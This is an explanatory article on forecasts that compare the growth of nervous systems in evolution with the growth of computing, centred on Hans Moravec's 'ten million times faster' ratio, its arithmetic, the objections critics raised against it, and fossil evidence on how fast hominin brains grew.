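# Comparing the growth of brains in evolution with the growth of computing: a forecasting argument and its record

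## What is compared, and how the arithmetic works

Since the 1970s, some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have compared the growth of nervous systems in evolution with the growth of computers, hoping to use the difference to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The best-known figure comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he wrote that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems grew during human evolution.

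A forecaster can use a factor like this to convert geological time into calendar time, as Moravec (2003) did explicitly in *Robots, After All*. By his dates, the first many-celled animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, which is ten million times faster. At that pace, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take robotics about 35 years, until roughly 2038. Moravec said the estimate holds if evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty", an assumption that the arithmetic itself does nothing to support.

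### Doubling time and rate ratio

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If N₀ is its size at the start and r its growth rate, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. Setting N(T) equal to 2N₀ gives e^(rT) = 2, and taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides gives

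T = ln 2 / r

with ln 2 about 0.693. Two measurements are enough for an estimate of r: divide the later value by the earlier one, take the natural logarithm, and divide that by the time between them.

If a quantity rises fivefold every year, then r = ln 5, or about 1.609 per year, and the doubling time is T = 0.693 / 1.609, which is 0.431 years or about 5.2 months. The rate r differs from the yearly percentage increase. A rise of 49% a year means r = ln 1.49, or about 0.40, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Using 0.49 for r would wrongly give 1.4 years.

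The formula also works for brains, with time measured in millions of years instead of years. In "Ripples and Puddles" (2000), an essay for the online magazine Edge, Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, half a billion years ago, growing from fractions of a microgram to several kilograms. Growth from half a microgram to five kilograms is a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings, which over 500 million years is one doubling about every 15 million years. Palaeontologists measure such rates in darwins, a unit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined in 1949 as a change by a factor of e in a million years. A doubling every 15 million years is about 0.046 darwins.

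The rate ratio R is the biological doubling time divided by the computing doubling time:

R = T(biology) / T(computing)

Moravec put the doubling time for computers at two years in the three decades before the 1980s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year in the late 1990s. Dividing 15 million years by these figures gives values for R of 7.5 million, 10 million and 15 million respectively, so "ten million" is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

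Because R has no unit, a forecaster can compute it without deciding how much computing is equivalent to a neuron. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec compared numbers of neurons with bits of memory and pointed out that the alignment between them was arbitrary. Counting a thousand bits per neuron instead of one would shift one curve relative to the other without changing either slope.

Forecasting a date usually requires an exchange rate between neurons and computing power. In a 1998 paper in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec equated the brain's 100 billion neurons with 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or a thousand instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, and meant it for very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together.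 If the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years if computing power doubles yearly and more than eight if it doubles every two and a half years.

### Measures of the brain

Brain mass, in grams, is the simplest measure, but brains rarely fossilise. For extinct animals, palaeontologists use endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. In mammals the brain nearly fills this space, and brain tissue is only slightly denser than water, so the volume in cubic centimetres is close to the brain's mass in grams. In many fishes and reptiles the brain fills much less of the space, so the volume overstates its size.

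Relative brain size is the size of an animal's brain compared with the size expected for its body. It can stay constant while brain mass grows. If a lineage's brain doubles in mass and its body grows enough to double the expected brain mass too, a forecaster would count one doubling using mass but no growth using relative size.

Neuron count seems more useful to an engineer than brain mass, since neurons do the signalling, but for extinct animals it has to be guessed from living relatives. Moravec's list runs from perhaps a few hundred neurons in wormlike animals 570 million years ago to about 100 billion in humans. If the first figure is 300, the count doubled about 28 times, or once every 20 million years or so. That doubling time is a third longer than the one he gave for mass, partly because the mass figures end with whales and elephants, whose brains weigh several kilograms, while the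 neuron figures end with humans.

### Measures of computing

Speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second. Moravec measured it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The usual unit in AI is now FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar buys.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, not the speed at which they are performed. Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 16,000 years for that, so developers run many chips at once. Brain mass is not an obvious counterpart to this total, because it measures an organ and training is a process. If training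 compute resembles anything in biology, it resembles the processing a brain does while it learns, or perhaps the whole course of evolution.

These quantities grow at very different rates. The table gives figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *What you need to know about AI chips*, both updated in November 2026, and from its analyses of chip speed and training compute since 2010. The last column divides Moravec's 15 million years by each doubling time.

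| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip on machine-learning work | since 2015 | 1.6× | 1.5 years | 10 million |
| Speed of one chip, 16-bit numbers only | since 2016 | 1.36× | 2.3 years | 7 million |
| Price-performance across chip generations | since the early 2010s | 1.32× | 2.5 years | 6 million |
| Price-performance of the average purchase | since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 9 million |
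| Training compute, AI models generally | since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months | 32 million |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 35 million |

With the biological side fixed, then, the ratio still varies about sixfold according to what the forecaster counts as the growth of computing.

The two rows for speed differ largely because designers have built circuits specialised for AI and made the arithmetic less precise. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks designers had made most of the easy gains of this kind by 2025.

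To calculate the recent price-performance figure, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of all chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplied each chip's speed by the bit width of its numbers so that a switch to lower-precision arithmetic would not count as progress. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes Epoch's estimate of 2.5 years for the longer period. Within the recent period, price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The growth rate calculated for brains depends at least as much on the interval chosen.

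Training compute grows faster than the other two mainly because developers keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× annual improvement in price-performance gives 5.2×, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI observes. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The rate ratio of 35 million therefore reflects growing budgets more than better electronics. Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030, but ten more years of growth at 3.5× a year would multiply the cost of a training run by about 275,000.

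Small differences in doubling time also compound quickly. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every 18 months, OpenAI's figure for Moore's law, it would have grown 12-fold over the same period. The forecasting group AI Impacts reproduces OpenAI's analysis without having checked it.

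### Enabling condition, pacing factor, sufficient condition

A ratio of growth rates contains no term for intelligence, so a forecaster who uses it to draw conclusions about intelligence needs a further claim about how computing power or brain size affects intelligence. Writers on the subject often conflate three such claims.

Computing power is an enabling condition if intelligence requires it but also requires something else. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) contains such a claim in its complaint that AI researchers had been working on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". If computing power is only an enabling condition, the growth of hardware gives only an earliest date for intelligent machines, and they could arrive any length of time after it.

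Calling computing power the pacing factor means that its growth sets the speed of progress, while other inputs, such as ideas, programs and data, keep up. *Power and Presence* opens with this claim: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." Moravec was thinking of the history of AI, his own field. The computers available to researchers stayed near 1 MIPS for decades, and when their power rose in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. A forecaster needs something like this claim to get an expected date from a hardware trend, rather than only an earliest date.

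In his Edge essay, Moravec came close to saying that enough hardware is sufficient for machine intelligence, whatever else is missing. He wrote that when insight fails, "Darwinian trial and error will suffice". But he also called for a vigorous development effort and well-chosen selection criteria, which hardware alone does not provide.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and the director of the Stanford laboratory where Moravec then worked, took a different view on each of these points. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary, so power was not sufficient. He also thought that more power was not strictly necessary, because existing computers could achieve human-level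 intelligence if programmed well enough. Yet he granted that more power might well speed progress, since the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted. These positions are consistent, and someone who holds them can accept all of Moravec's doubling times and still reject his dates.

The same distinctions apply to brains. Human intelligence may have required a large brain even if brain size did not set the pace at which intelligence evolved. Size alone is probably not sufficient, since some whales have larger brains than humans.

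A comparison of this kind has to specify what is measured on each side, over what interval, and how that quantity is connected to intelligence. In his 35-year forecast of 2003, Moravec measured the progress of robots by the animals they resembled, and set about 20 years of robotics against 200 million years of evolution. To connect this to intelligence, he assumed that evolutionary time tracks engineering difficulty. His reason, given in 2000, was that nature performed its experiments at a roughly steady rate, even while the complexity of brains grew exponentially. If so, elapsed time is a fair measure of how much searching evolution did. But engineers may not have to search through the same problems, and the stretch from guppy to human may be harder for them, per year of evolution, than the stretch before it.

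## Moravec's claim that computers evolve ten million times faster

Moravec's early essays compare technology with evolution but do not give the figure of ten million. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that technology develops by essentially the same process as living things, because people try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines of work. People can also foresee the outcome of simple situations and exchange ideas in bulk, which biological evolution cannot. He concluded that civilisation was developing new capabilities "orders of magnitude faster".

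In 1976 Moravec did calculate the gap in computing power between the human brain and the computers in AI laboratories, which he put at a factor of about a million. One calculation was based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending a million-point image ten times a second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on such an image, such as detecting edges. On these assumptions, the visual system would perform 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this figure to about 100,000 for vision because a programmed computer could skip operations it did not need.

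The other calculation used information theory. Moravec defined computing power as the logarithm of the number of states a system can move to next, divided by the time the move takes. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each either fires or doesn't in any millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 could reach at most 27 million bits per second, so by this measure the brain is about 1.5 million times as powerful.

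Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a thousand dollars bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. On this forecast, by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, which together would have the power of a brain.

A PDP-10 executed about one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS, so the 1976 essay implies that a brain's computing power is roughly a million MIPS. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate to 100 million MIPS, so the gap he described between computers and the brain hardly closed as computers improved. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he still thought a typical personal computer would have to be a million times more powerful to perform like a brain.

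The comparison with evolution became more specific over the same years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec wrote that technology evolves so much faster than DNA that biology "seems to stand still". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he drew what he called a loose parallel with the evolution of animal intelligence, matching industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible.

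Moravec gave the factor of ten million in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, but did not include a doubling time for nervous systems. He gave one two years later in his Edge essay, where he attributed the difference in speed to human foresight and culture, which allow "bigger, quicker steps than blind Darwinian evolution".

### Rebuilding the ratio

The 15 million years is the doubling time for the heaviest nervous systems alive at any time, whatever animals they belonged to. The count of 33 doublings is based on growth from half a microgram to five kilograms. Moravec's wording is looser ("fractional micrograms" and "several kilograms"), but the result hardly depends on the exact weights chosen. Growth from 0.9 micrograms to 3 kilograms takes 31.6 doublings, or one every 15.8 million years. Growth from 0.1 micrograms to 8 kilograms takes 36.2, or one every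 13.8 million years. With computers doubling every one to two years, these weights give a ratio of about 7 million to 16 million, compared with 7.5 million to 15 million using Moravec's round figure of 15 million years.

The rate looks stable because it is an average over half a billion years. Moravec mentioned several sudden declines, when catastrophes killed off the largest animals, and rapid regrowth afterwards. The average doesn't show these episodes or the rate over any shorter period, such as the few million years in which human brains grew.

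In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec reached nearly the same ratio from his comparison of animals' neurons with the memory bits of common large computers:

| Animals | Million years ago | Neurons | Computers with a similar number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 |
| First vertebrates | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | 370 | a few million | 1965 |
| Small mammals | 220 | several hundred million | 1985 |
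| Small primates | less than 65 | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 30 | 20 billion | 2000 |
| Humans | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (his forecast) |

Animals took 570 million years to get from the first row of the list to the last, and computers took 65 years, a ratio of 8.8 million. In Moravec's summary, computers grew as much in a decade as large nervous systems did in a hundred million years. If the primates date from 60 million years ago, the ratio for each pair of neighbouring rows ranges from 6 million to 16 million.

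Moravec described this as a comparison of the biggest nervous systems, but his list does not always use the biggest. By his own account, dinosaurs had brains of several billion neurons when small mammals had several hundred million. If he had used the dinosaurs, the curve for brains would have reached the level of 1995 computers before the dinosaurs died out, then risen little until the apes. The overall ratio would not change, because the endpoints would be the same, but the curves for brains and computers would no longer rise in parallel.

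Memory is also a different quantity from the speed Moravec used elsewhere. The difference matters little if the two have grown together, as he argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He observed that computers had kept to roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS since the first electronic machines, because customers who had too little of either would buy more of it.

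### From a ratio to a date

None of these ratios can date the arrival of human-level machines. If computers now have power C, a brain is worth B in the same units, and computing power doubles every T years, the time until they are equal is

t = T · log₂(B / C)

The formula does not include the doubling time of nervous systems. If palaeontologists found that brains had grown ten times more slowly than Moravec thought, the ratio would rise to 100 million, but the forecast date would stay the same.

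Moravec's 35-year forecast from 2003 did turn evolutionary time into calendar time, but it also relied partly on a conversion between nervous tissue and computing. He needed to know which animal the robots of the day had caught up with, and he chose the guppy partly because he had rated its brain at 1,000 MIPS, the power of a good desktop computer in 2000. That rating depends on such a conversion, as does his estimate for the human brain.

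### The retina as a yardstick

For this conversion Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers had also taught computers to do. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals, since he had worked on robot vision for decades. Moravec set out the calculation in the 1998 paper:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
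2. Each fibre delivers about ten such reports a second, so the retina makes ten million detections a second.
3. An efficient robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
5. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

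The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in his December 2000 article.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec refined his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power by counting only the part of the retina that processes images, a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick in a tissue half a millimetre thick. He estimated that this layer weighs 0.02 grams. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded that up to 100 million. Counting the full thickness of the retina, five times as much tissue, would have given 15 million by the same method, so the estimate depends on how much of the retina is counted, even if one accepts the retina as a sample of the brain.

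Moravec offered two checks on the result, one of which concerns memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. At the usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, this agrees with his figure of 100 million MIPS. But the agreement is weak evidence, because one byte per synapse is a round guess and Moravec pointed out that faster and slower machines depart from the usual ratio.

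His other check was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It used specialised chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since the machine and the champion played about equally well, he inferred that Kasparov's brain plays chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. He found that plausible for the best player in the world and took it as support for the retina estimate.

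The match could hardly have contradicted Moravec's estimate. Nobody had measured the efficiency of Kasparov's brain, and Moravec obtained the figure of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate he was testing. If the brain were worth 10 billion MIPS, the efficiency would be about one part in 3,000, which could also seem plausible given how recently humans began to play chess. The match does show that a machine with far less computing power than Moravec's estimate for the whole brain could equal the best human at one intellectual task.

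Moravec's target was 100 million MIPS. The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he did not expect their owners to use them to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the computers that served as their brains cost about $1,000. He predicted suitable computers in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

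Moravec expected the trend to continue because earlier predictions of its end had failed. In the mid-1970s the finest details on chips were approaching three micrometres, close to the wavelength of the light used to print them, and many experienced engineers wrote that the limit was near. Manufacturers moved to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulators, many of which already existed in research laboratories, and progress sped up. Moravec thought the worries of 1996, about wiring, heat and the cost of factories, would also prove wrong.

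The forecast does not quite follow from the doubling time he gave. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, so they still had to improve by a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, the rate he reported for the late 1990s, or until 2027 at one every 18 months. His date therefore fits the slower pace of the 1980s better than the "present rate" he attributed it to. In *Rise of the Robots* he allowed 30 to 40 years for a millionfold gap, again at the present pace, which amounts to a doubling every 18 months to two years. He may have been allowing for delays, but he did not say so.

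### Sandberg's objections

The journal published comments on the paper, with Moravec's answers, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, gave the most detailed criticism of the yardstick. He doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, because evolution has optimised it heavily for one job and its wiring repeats the same pattern throughout. It also has to be flat to work as a light detector, whereas the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network and could hold much more computing power in the same volume.

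Sandberg also thought Moravec had scaled up wrongly from the retina to the brain. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But using this smaller ratio would lower the estimate, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by it gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain.

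His own estimate, which did not use the retina, did come out higher. He assumed that the cortex has 30 billion cells, grouped into columns of about 100 neurons that each represent one unit of thought. That makes, in round numbers, 100 million columns. If each column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 100 trillion links. At 100 nerve impulses a second, the links carry 10¹⁶ impulses a second. At one computer instruction per impulse, matching the cortex would take 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

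Moravec replied that he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that two small neurons need about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour the most computing per cubic millimetre, however many neurons that takes. He conceded that the retina may not be typical, and that his figure could therefore be too high or too low. It could be too high because the retina, which has to be thin and transparent and is vital to survival, may have evolved to be more densely packed than other tissue. It could be too low because the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, may have evolved better designs.

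Sandberg and Moravec disagreed mainly about what a computer has to reproduce. Sandberg counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons and allowed one instruction for each. Moravec thought such a count measured "the fuss in doing it", because an engineer can get the same result with far fewer steps. He could point to programs that did this for the retina, but in 1998 there were none for the parts of the cortex that handle language or planning, so he was assuming that engineers would find equally efficient shortcuts there.

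Starting from the retina's output protects the estimate against one kind of objection. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, tiny tubes inside each neuron, might take part in computation and raise the computing power required by at least a factor of 100. Moravec answered that his comparison already covers whatever happens inside the retina's cells, because it starts from their output. This holds as long as the retina outputs only edges and movements, and neurons elsewhere use no mechanism that retinal neurons lack.

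If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the date is delayed by only 6.6 doubling times, because a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. The table starts from 100 MIPS in 1997.

| Doubling time | Date for 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | Date for 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 | 2024 | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2037 | 10.0 years |
| 2 years | 2037 | 2050 | 13.3 years |

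With Moravec's figure for the brain held fixed, switching between his slowest and fastest doubling times moves the predicted date by 20 years. The computing trend is therefore a larger source of uncertainty here than the dispute with Sandberg. A slower trend also means that any error in the brain estimate shifts the date further. If the price-performance of chips doubles only every 2.5 years, as it has across chip generations since the early 2010s, a hundredfold error shifts the date by 16.6 years.

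### Retracing the path of evolution

These dates are all for hardware. McCarthy, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch each doubted, for different reasons, that intelligence would follow on schedule. Moravec answered that engineers could repeat the course of vertebrate evolution. Natural intelligence arose in small steps, and every animal along the way was good enough to survive, so a path of small, useful improvements exists. If each robot on a similar path is good enough to sell, a company can fund the next one from the proceeds, and nobody needs a theory of intelligence in advance.

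Moravec had already explained in 1976 why small steps make such a search feasible. A device with 30 parts, each of two possible kinds, has about a billion possible designs. An engineer who builds it in six stages of five parts has to compare only 32 designs at each stage, or 192 in all, plus perhaps another 64 to plan how the stages fit together. Moravec acknowledged that the product will probably be less efficient than the best of the billion, but neither evolution nor engineering needs the best design.

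By 2000 Moravec had developed the idea into a forecast for a series of robots. He expected the first general-purpose robots by about 2010. They would have 5,000 MIPS, like a lizard, and follow fixed programs. Robots with 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse, would learn from reward and punishment, and robots with 5 million MIPS, like a monkey, would rehearse tasks in a simulation before trying them. At 100 million MIPS, robots would reason abstractly, as humans do. In *Rise of the Robots* he put this last stage at 2040. Going from lizard to human takes 14 doublings, so the schedule allows about two years for each. In 1998 Moravec described the plan as four decades of robot evolution that would roughly parallel 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, which is again a factor of ten million.

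The plan depends on intermediate robots finding buyers, and Moravec's own account of the industry was discouraging. About 10,000 mobile robots were at work worldwide in 1999, and the companies that had made them were struggling or had closed. Customers sent back machines that worked for a month and then wedged themselves into corners or fell down stairs; they wanted six months without a serious mistake. An insect species with the same abilities can survive because insects reproduce using few resources and many can die without ending the species. A robot company cannot rely on that, so a step that worked in evolution may not be viable in a market. Moravec thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough to overcome this obstacle.

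Moravec also argued from the size of evolution's search. In his exchange with Hanson, he estimated that evolution needed no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, to produce human intelligence. Engineers would have to run about 800 million experiments every second to match that number in 40 years, so each of their trials must achieve far more than one animal's life does. Moravec thought this might be possible because engineers had already covered much of the ground and could cheat "by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". He did not estimate how much these advantages would help.

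On 28 March 1998, Moravec added a condition that his other statements of the ratio leave out. Hanson had asked whether progress would speed up if a few researchers received all the computers, and Moravec replied with a simple model. If the price of computing halves every year, a thousand researchers who start with a 100-MIPS workstation each will each have 100 million MIPS in year 20. If their employer dismisses all but ten and spends the savings on supercomputers for them, those ten will have that much power by year 14.

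Moravec did not believe that the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error in the time available. He wrote that information technology had been repeating the evolution of nervous systems at about ten million times the speed "because hundreds of thousands of workers have made frequent small and occasional large contributions". Many of those contributions depended on luck, and luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets". On this view, an industry of a certain size happened to reach that speed, so a forecaster who projects it forward is also assuming that the industry will keep enough people working on the problem.

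## How fast brains grew, and why the ratio depends on the interval

Moravec's factor of ten million depends on his estimate that the heaviest nervous systems doubled in mass every 15 million years. Studies of other animals over other periods give doubling times from 45 million years down to little more than a thousand years. Dividing these by an 18-month doubling time for computing power gives ratios from 30 million down to less than a thousand.

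### Half a billion years of animals

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest animal brains, more than twice Moravec's. He derived it from two trends, citing a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Since the Cambrian explosion about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal had doubled roughly every 70 million years, and relative brain size had doubled roughly every 50 million.

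Relative brain size here means brain volume divided by body volume raised to the power 2/3. On this rule an animal eight times as large as another should have a brain four times as large. If E is the size of the brain, P the size of the body and k the relative brain size, then

E = k · P^(2/3)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of k and P add up, with the rate for the body multiplied by 2/3. Each growth rate is ln 2 divided by a doubling time, and the ln 2 cancels:

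1/T(brain) = 1/50 + (2/3)/70 = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295 per million years

The doubling time is 1/0.0295, or about 34 million years, which gives 16 doublings since the Cambrian explosion. About a third of the growth comes from larger bodies alone.

Adding the two rates is valid only if both describe the same animals, and they do not. The largest living animal is the blue whale, while humans have unusually large brains for their size. Multiplying the two extremes gives the brain of an animal that has never existed, a 100-tonne whale with a human's relative brain size. By the two-thirds rule, its brain would weigh about 170 kilograms, roughly twenty times as much as the heaviest real brain.

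If the mismatch had always been twentyfold, it would not affect the doubling time. But perhaps the largest animal of the early Cambrian also had the largest brain relative to its body. In that case the mismatch has grown from nothing to twentyfold, and about four of the 16 doublings never took place in any animal. With only the other 12, the doubling time would be about 46 million years.

Hanson's trend for bodies, by contrast, may be too slow. A doubling every 70 million years multiplies mass by about 230 over 550 million years. Working back from a 100-tonne whale gives a Cambrian animal of more than 400 kilograms, far heavier than any that palaeontologists have found. If the largest bodies grew faster than Hanson assumed, the largest brains probably did too. This may partly explain why Moravec, who started from a fraction of a microgram, counted 33 doublings over nearly the same period.

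In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman (2024) made a similar estimate using neurons. He suggested that if brains had a Moore's law, the number of neurons might double about every 30 million years, though he called this a tremendous oversimplification. He compared flatworms, with about 10,000 neurons 500 million years ago, with humans, who have about 100 billion. That ten-millionfold increase takes about 23 doublings, or one every 21.5 million years, which is faster than his estimate.

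The long-run estimates differ by a factor of about two, which matters little for an order of magnitude. The bigger problem is that each is based on a single line through half a billion years. The astronomer Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, thought the line was a good description. In *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth* (1981), he reported that Russell had found relative brain size rising at a "remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years. Drake took this as a sign that intelligence will appear wherever conditions and time allow.

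Russell's own estimates of the growth rate varied by period and by group of animals. He thought the trend in the highest relative brain size had changed about 230 million years ago, near the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. He also estimated that the average relative brain size of mammals had doubled over the last 45 million years, while that of the human family had doubled in two million. These two doubling times give ratios of 30 million and 1.3 million, so a forecaster could get either ratio from Russell's estimates, depending on which group of animals they chose.

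### The last few million years

Fossils of human ancestors show the fast end of this range in more detail. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies from the previous fifty years, covering 233 fossil skulls of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Where studies disagreed about a skull's volume or age, he used the median. He left out children, the heavy-jawed side branch of hominins, and two small-brained species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*.

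The skulls span 3.19 million years. Gingerich fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of endocranial volume and found a slope of 0.416 per million years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by this slope gives a doubling time of 1.67 million years. The line rises from about 375 cubic centimetres at the start to 1,412 today, slightly less than two doublings. The doubling time for brains is 1.1 million times the 18-month doubling time for computers.

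Choosing a different set of skulls hardly changes the result. Gingerich also analysed each study separately in a supplement, and the first five have slopes between 0.386 and 0.454 per million years. The steepest comes from a 1984 compilation by Kenneth Beals and colleagues, which has 99 skulls spanning 2.49 million years. At that rate the brain doubles in size in about 1.5 million years, and the ratio is almost exactly one million. The shallowest, from a 1997 study of the genus *Homo* alone, gives a doubling time of 1.8 million years and a ratio of 1.2 million.

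Using a longer interval makes more difference to the doubling time. The review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a brain size of around 350 millilitres for the earliest hominins and an average of 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* in the late Palaeolithic, some seven million years later. That is a little over two doublings, averaging 3.3 million years each. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, described a tripling over four million years, or one doubling every 2.5 million years. The doubling time gets longer as the starting point moves back, because brains seem to have grown little in the earlier part of the period.

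Even within the last 3.2 million years growth was uneven. To allow for errors in dating, Gingerich grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years and tested every run of five or more periods for which he had skulls. He found four phases:

| Phase | Million years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3.2 to 2.0 | little change |
| II | 2.0 to 1.5 | increase |
| III | 1.5 to 0.7 | little change |
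| IV | 0.7 to 0.01 | increase |

Since the end of phase IV, about 10,000 years ago, brains have shrunk slightly, so a forecaster who used only this period would find no doubling time. Phases I and III, which together make up almost two thirds of the record, also show little or no growth. If all the growth fell in phases II and IV, which together last about 1.2 million years, brains doubled every 620,000 years while they were growing. The ratio would then be about 410,000.

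The phases depend partly on how the data are grouped. When Gingerich grouped the data into periods of 50,000 years, he could no longer distinguish the phases of increase from random drift. With periods of 200,000 years he could, but the flat phases now looked random. The turning points stayed near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago in most analyses. He found no simple explanation for these turning points in the records of climate, other animals or human behaviour.

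### Growth within species

Gingerich treated the skulls as one broad lineage, without sorting them into species. A rising trend in such a collection could mean either that brains grew within each species, or that each species stayed much the same while new, larger-brained species replaced old ones.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate the trend in brain size within species from the trend between species. They collected brain volumes for 285 fossil hominins from the last seven million years and 431 estimates of body mass. They split each fossil's age into two numbers, the average age for its species and the fossil's distance from that average. A statistical model could then estimate both trends at once, while allowing for body mass and how closely the species were related. They ran each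 model 1,000 times with different plausible family trees, dates, body masses and species labels.

Püschel and colleagues found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body mass than earlier members. Once their model accounted for body mass and this trend within species, how late a species lived did not predict its brain size, and neither did the number of times its lineage had split. They concluded that gradual change within populations explains the whole increase in relative brain size, with each gain persisting into later species as bodies also became larger.

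The trend was also steeper in later species. It was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, which lived more than two million years ago, and steepest in Neanderthals. This acceleration differs from a run of flat phases and bursts, but in both cases there is no single hominin doubling time to use in a rate ratio.

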